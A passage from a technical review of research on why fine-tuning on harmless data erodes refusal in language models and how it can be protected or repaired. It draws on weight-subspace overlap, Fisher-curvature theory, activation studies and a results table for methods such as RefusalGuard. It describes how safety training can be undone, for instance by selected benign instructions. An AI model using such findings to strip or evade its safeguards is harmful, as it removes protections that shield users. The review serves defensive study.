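A low-rank change uses few directions, but other abilities may use the same ones. Suppose refusal training and maths training each make a rank-one change to a layer, and the two directions in which they change its output have a cosine of 0.8. If we protect refusal by deleting the part of the maths update that lies along the refusal direction, we lose 64% of the maths update's squared norm.

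Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for this kind of overlap in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the models on maths problems mixed with harmful examples, then kept only the part of the weight change that lay along the main directions in which alignment had originally changed the weights. If those directions were specific to safety, keeping only that part should have affected harmfulness much more than maths performance.

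In Qwen-2.5 3B, the full fine-tuning update raised maths accuracy from 61% to 73% and average harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale of 1 to 5. Keeping only the part of the update along the top half of the alignment directions gave 65% and 1.69, which is 33% of the maths gain and 42% of the rise in harmfulness. Filtering out those directions would therefore remove much of the useful learning along with the harm.

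Ponkshe and colleagues also compared the main directions of different weight changes. If $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ hold perpendicular unit vectors for the $k_1$ and $k_2$ main directions of two changes, the overlap is

$$\frac{\|Q_1^\top Q_2\|_F^2}{\min(k_1,k_2)},$$

which is 1 when one set of directions lies entirely within the other and 0 when they are at right angles. Changes from harmful training overlapped more with changes from maths training than with the original alignment change. This is evidence against a region of the weights that only safety training uses.

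In their last experiment, Ponkshe and colleagues applied the same measure to activations. The main directions for maths prompts and harmful prompts overlapped more than expected by chance, and sometimes more than the main directions for two sets of harmful prompts. The measure can't establish their conclusion that safety is not linearly separable. If all harmful requests lie near +5 on a line and all harmless ones near −5, the two sets span the same direction and have an overlap of 1, yet a threshold at 0 separates them perfectly. They also don't appear to subtract the mean activation, so a component common to all prompts would increase the overlap.

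The weight results are therefore more convincing. They are consistent with LoX, which can strengthen refusal through directions shared with other abilities, but makes the model somewhat less helpful. Jain and colleagues' toy models may have been unusual in that their safety changes barely affected safe inputs.

### How harmless training could bend towards refusal

Springer and colleagues offer a theory of how training that seems unrelated to refusal could still damage it. It uses the Fisher information matrix $F$, which measures how strongly small changes in the weights alter the model's probabilities for its safe replies. They assume that those replies were ideal before fine-tuning. If training then moves the weights by $\Delta\theta$, the loss of safety is approximately

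$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^\top F\,\Delta\theta .$$

The eigenvalues of $F$ measure its curvature, or how sensitive safety is to movement in each direction. When Springer and colleagues estimated $F$ from 100 safe replies, a few directions had much higher curvature than the rest.

The first result concerns updates in a random direction. For an update of length $\eta$ in a model with $n$ weights, the expected loss is about $\eta^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(F)/2n$, where $\mathrm{Tr}(F)$ is the sum of the curvatures. The average damage therefore depends on the total curvature, not on how many directions it is spread across. For example, random updates do the same average damage to a model with a curvature of 100 along one direction as to a model with a curvature of 1 along each of 100 directions. But the median damage is less than half as large in the first model, because most random updates have only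 a small component along its one sensitive direction. Concentration may even offer slight protection against unrelated training.

Real updates are not random, and the theory sets out three conditions under which they would still do damage:

1. Nearly all the curvature of $F$ lies along a few directions.
2. The fine-tuning gradient starts out almost at right angles to them.
3. As the weights move, the gradient turns towards them.

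Two weights, $x$ and $y$, are enough to show how this works. Suppose safety depends only on $y$, with a loss of $\tfrac12\lambda y^2$, and the new task has the loss $-x + cxy$. Training starts at (0, 0), where the gradient is (−1, 0), so the first step changes only $x$. Once $x$ is above zero, the gradient has a component $cx$ along $y$. After a short training time $t$, $x$ is about $t$ and $y$ is about $-ct^2/2$, so the safety loss is about

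$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda\left(\frac{ct^2}{2}\right)^2 = \frac{\lambda c^2t^4}{8}.$$

Doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. Springer and colleagues prove a similar lower bound for early training in general. They argue that this explains sudden safety failures and that defences which check the gradient only at the start will miss the problem.

Fourth-power growth is slow early in training. If training moved $y$ directly at a steady rate $a$, the damage would be $\tfrac12\lambda a^2t^2$, which is larger until $t$ reaches $2a/c$. The bound depends on how sensitive safety is to movement in certain directions and how strongly the new task's gradient turns towards them. It doesn't require refusal to have few dimensions, and would hold with a thousand such directions as long as the gradient turned towards them.

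Springer and colleagues did not measure this turning, because the calculation takes too much computing power for large models. Instead, they used $F$ to score the weight changes from seven fine-tuning datasets in Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. When they trained all the weights, the score was generally higher for the datasets that did more damage. But it missed one harmless-looking dataset, a selected set of ordinary instructions that raised Llama's average harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70 on a scale of 1 to 5. With LoRA, the score didn't clearly track the damage. Because the score uses the finished weight change, it can't show whether training moved directly towards the sensitive directions or turned towards them later.

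Guo and colleagues provide some indirect support. They started with a Llama model that had received extra safety training and refused all the harmful requests. After they trained it on the 100 harmless examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety, it answered 54% of the harmful requests, compared with 83% after training on random examples. Avoiding conflict at the start of this training helped but didn't prevent the collapse. When they measured conflict a second way, the selected examples sometimes weakened refusal more than random ones did.

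None of these experiments varies the number of dimensions while keeping the strength of refusal the same. Labunets's copies with 1 to 16 refusal openers would be a good starting point for one that does. If low rank makes refusal easier to lose, the copies with fewer openers should lose it sooner when all are fine-tuned on the same harmless data.

### When compliance outweighs refusal

Fine-tuning on harmless data might also preserve the model's ability to detect harmful requests and change only how it responds to them. We expect this to be possible because harmfulness and refusal are at least partly separate signals. Guo and colleagues call this a failure of routing, the late computation that produces a refusal once the model has detected harm.

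Part of their evidence comes from converting the activations at each layer into scores for refusal words and compliance words. In the Llama model with 10,000 extra safety examples, refusal scored higher by the last layers. After training on 100 harmless instructions, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and ended higher. Refusal was still a possible answer, but no longer the most likely one.

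Another experiment copied activations from the model before harmless training into the model after it. Replacing the last layer's activation restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal, but this was almost guaranteed because only a rescaling step and the output matrix come after that layer. The smaller effects of replacing activations in earlier layers are more informative, because they suggest that the fine-tuned model's later layers pushed the restored activations back towards compliance. However, those later layers also used information from earlier tokens that the experiment had not restored.

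Guo and colleagues also used the Fisher matrix. Before the extra safety training, the strongest direction in each block of weights held 49% of the measured curvature for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. The extra training reduced the largest curvatures for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. Training on harmless data raised the curvature in part of the last layer by a factor of 11 for refusals and 1.2 for science questions. Guo and colleagues conclude that this increase makes the route to refusal fragile.

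The curvature may instead result from how confidently the model refuses. The gradient for the first word of a refusal is proportional to $1-p_r$, and this version of the Fisher matrix uses squared gradients. If the probability of that word rises from 90% to 99%, the curvature falls a hundredfold even if nothing else changes. When harmless training makes refusals less likely, the curvature should rise again. This doesn't explain why the curvature in the middle layers kept falling, but the sharpening could still be a symptom of weaker refusal.

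Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, reached a similar conclusion about Llama-3-8B-Instruct by a different method. They measured the model's activations for harmful requests along one direction for harmfulness and another for compliance, before and after fine-tuning on harmless data. The activations hardly changed along the harmfulness direction but rose much more along the compliance direction. Harmful and harmless requests were still clearly separate in a two-dimensional plot after fine-tuning.

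The plot is weaker evidence than the measured shift, because the harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets and may separate only because they are worded differently. Still, both studies indicate that refusal can weaken a great deal without the model's representations of harmful and harmless requests becoming alike.

Later fine-tuning may weaken refusal simply because every harmless example teaches the model to open with a helpful reply. If the data contains few refusals, this tendency can spread to harmful requests. That would be the reverse of over-refusal, where training on refusals makes the model refuse harmless requests too, and it could happen even if refusal occupied many dimensions.

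### Repair from a few examples

Restoring refusal also takes few examples. Guo and colleagues found that after training on 100 harmless instructions, both model families went back to answering 0% of harmful requests with ten safety examples. After training on 5,000 instructions, the models needed 50. *Safety at One Shot* (January 2026) reports repairing fine-tuned models with a single safety example, and attributes this to the low rank of the gradient from safety examples. If many refusals require almost the same weight change, one example can supply most of it, so occupying few dimensions would make refusal easier to repair.

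Fast repair does not prove that the model's original safety knowledge survived, because models learn a fixed refusal quickly anyway. Showing that any of it survived would require the damaged model to learn from the ten examples faster than a base model does.

Starting the reply with a stock apology, without any further training, also lowered the share of harmful requests answered, from 86% to 35% in one Llama model and from 60% to 2% in another with more safety training. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the underlying representations survived. But even unaligned models usually continue such an opening as a refusal, so the effect may have little to do with safety training. The difference between the two models is more suggestive, because if the apology worked regardless of safety training, it should not work better in the model that had more of it.

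The repairs mostly left general ability unchanged, though accuracy on one reading test fell by 11 percentage points in one case. These tests don't show whether the repaired models also refused harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

### Protecting the refusal directions

In the closest measurement, the more damaged models had higher rank, whereas we might expect lower rank if training weakened refusal by collapsing activations further. In *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) used a filter to sort harmless training examples by how much they are likely to weaken refusal. They trained separate copies of three Llama and Qwen models on the 1,000 most damaging and the 1,000 least damaging examples. On one benchmark, Llama-3.1-8B answered 39% of harmful requests after training on the most damaging examples and none after training on the least damaging ones.

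For each copy, Li and colleagues used Pan and colleagues' method to fit a matrix to the activations for harmful requests, then computed its effective rank with the entropy definition. The rank was higher after fine-tuning on the most damaging examples, and the gap grew in deeper layers. In Pan and colleagues' work, such a matrix describes how training changed the activations, so its rank doesn't measure how many dimensions harmful requests occupy. Li and colleagues also compared two fine-tuned copies with each other, rather than a model before and after training. The two sets of examples differed in the length and style of their replies, and those differences alone could affect the rank.

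Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, tried to protect refusal directly. Their method freezes the model and trains small edits to its activations. It first finds a cone of refusal directions, like those of Wollschläger and colleagues, and lets $P$ be the projection onto the subspace that the cone spans. If an edit changes an activation by $\delta$, the training objective is

$$\text{task loss} + \lambda\,\|P\delta\|^2 ,$$

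averaged over the edited positions and added up over layers. The model can change freely in other directions but pays a penalty for changes along the refusal directions.

The main test involved fine-tuning models on a few harmful examples. The table compares RefusalGuard with LoRA, circuit breaking and representation bending, which pushes safe and unsafe activations apart.

| Method | Harmful requests answered, Llama-3.1-8B | Harmful requests answered, Gemma-2-9B | Maths accuracy, Llama | Maths accuracy, Gemma |
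|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 70.5% | 69.0% | 76.0% | 70.5% |
| Circuit breaking | 23.0% | 26.0% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Representation bending | 12.0% | 14.5% | 70.5% | 65.0% |
| RefusalGuard | 0.9% | 1.3% | 67.0% | 60.4% |

RefusalGuard preserved refusal best but scored lowest on maths and on the other two tests of general ability. Its success on safety is good evidence that changes along the refusal directions matter when the training data is harmful. It is weaker evidence about harmless fine-tuning, because a method that prevented all learning would also stop a model from learning what harmful examples teach. Penalising changes in a random subspace of the same size would help to show whether the refusal directions themselves make the difference.

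Asif and Amiri also found that harmful fine-tuning without the penalty moved the refusal cone and left activations for harmful requests less aligned with the original cone. They conclude that fine-tuning displaces the refusal geometry, but Guo and colleagues found that much of the internal signal survives. The training data may explain the difference. Harmful examples directly teach a model to answer requests it should refuse, while harmless ones only strengthen its general tendency to help.
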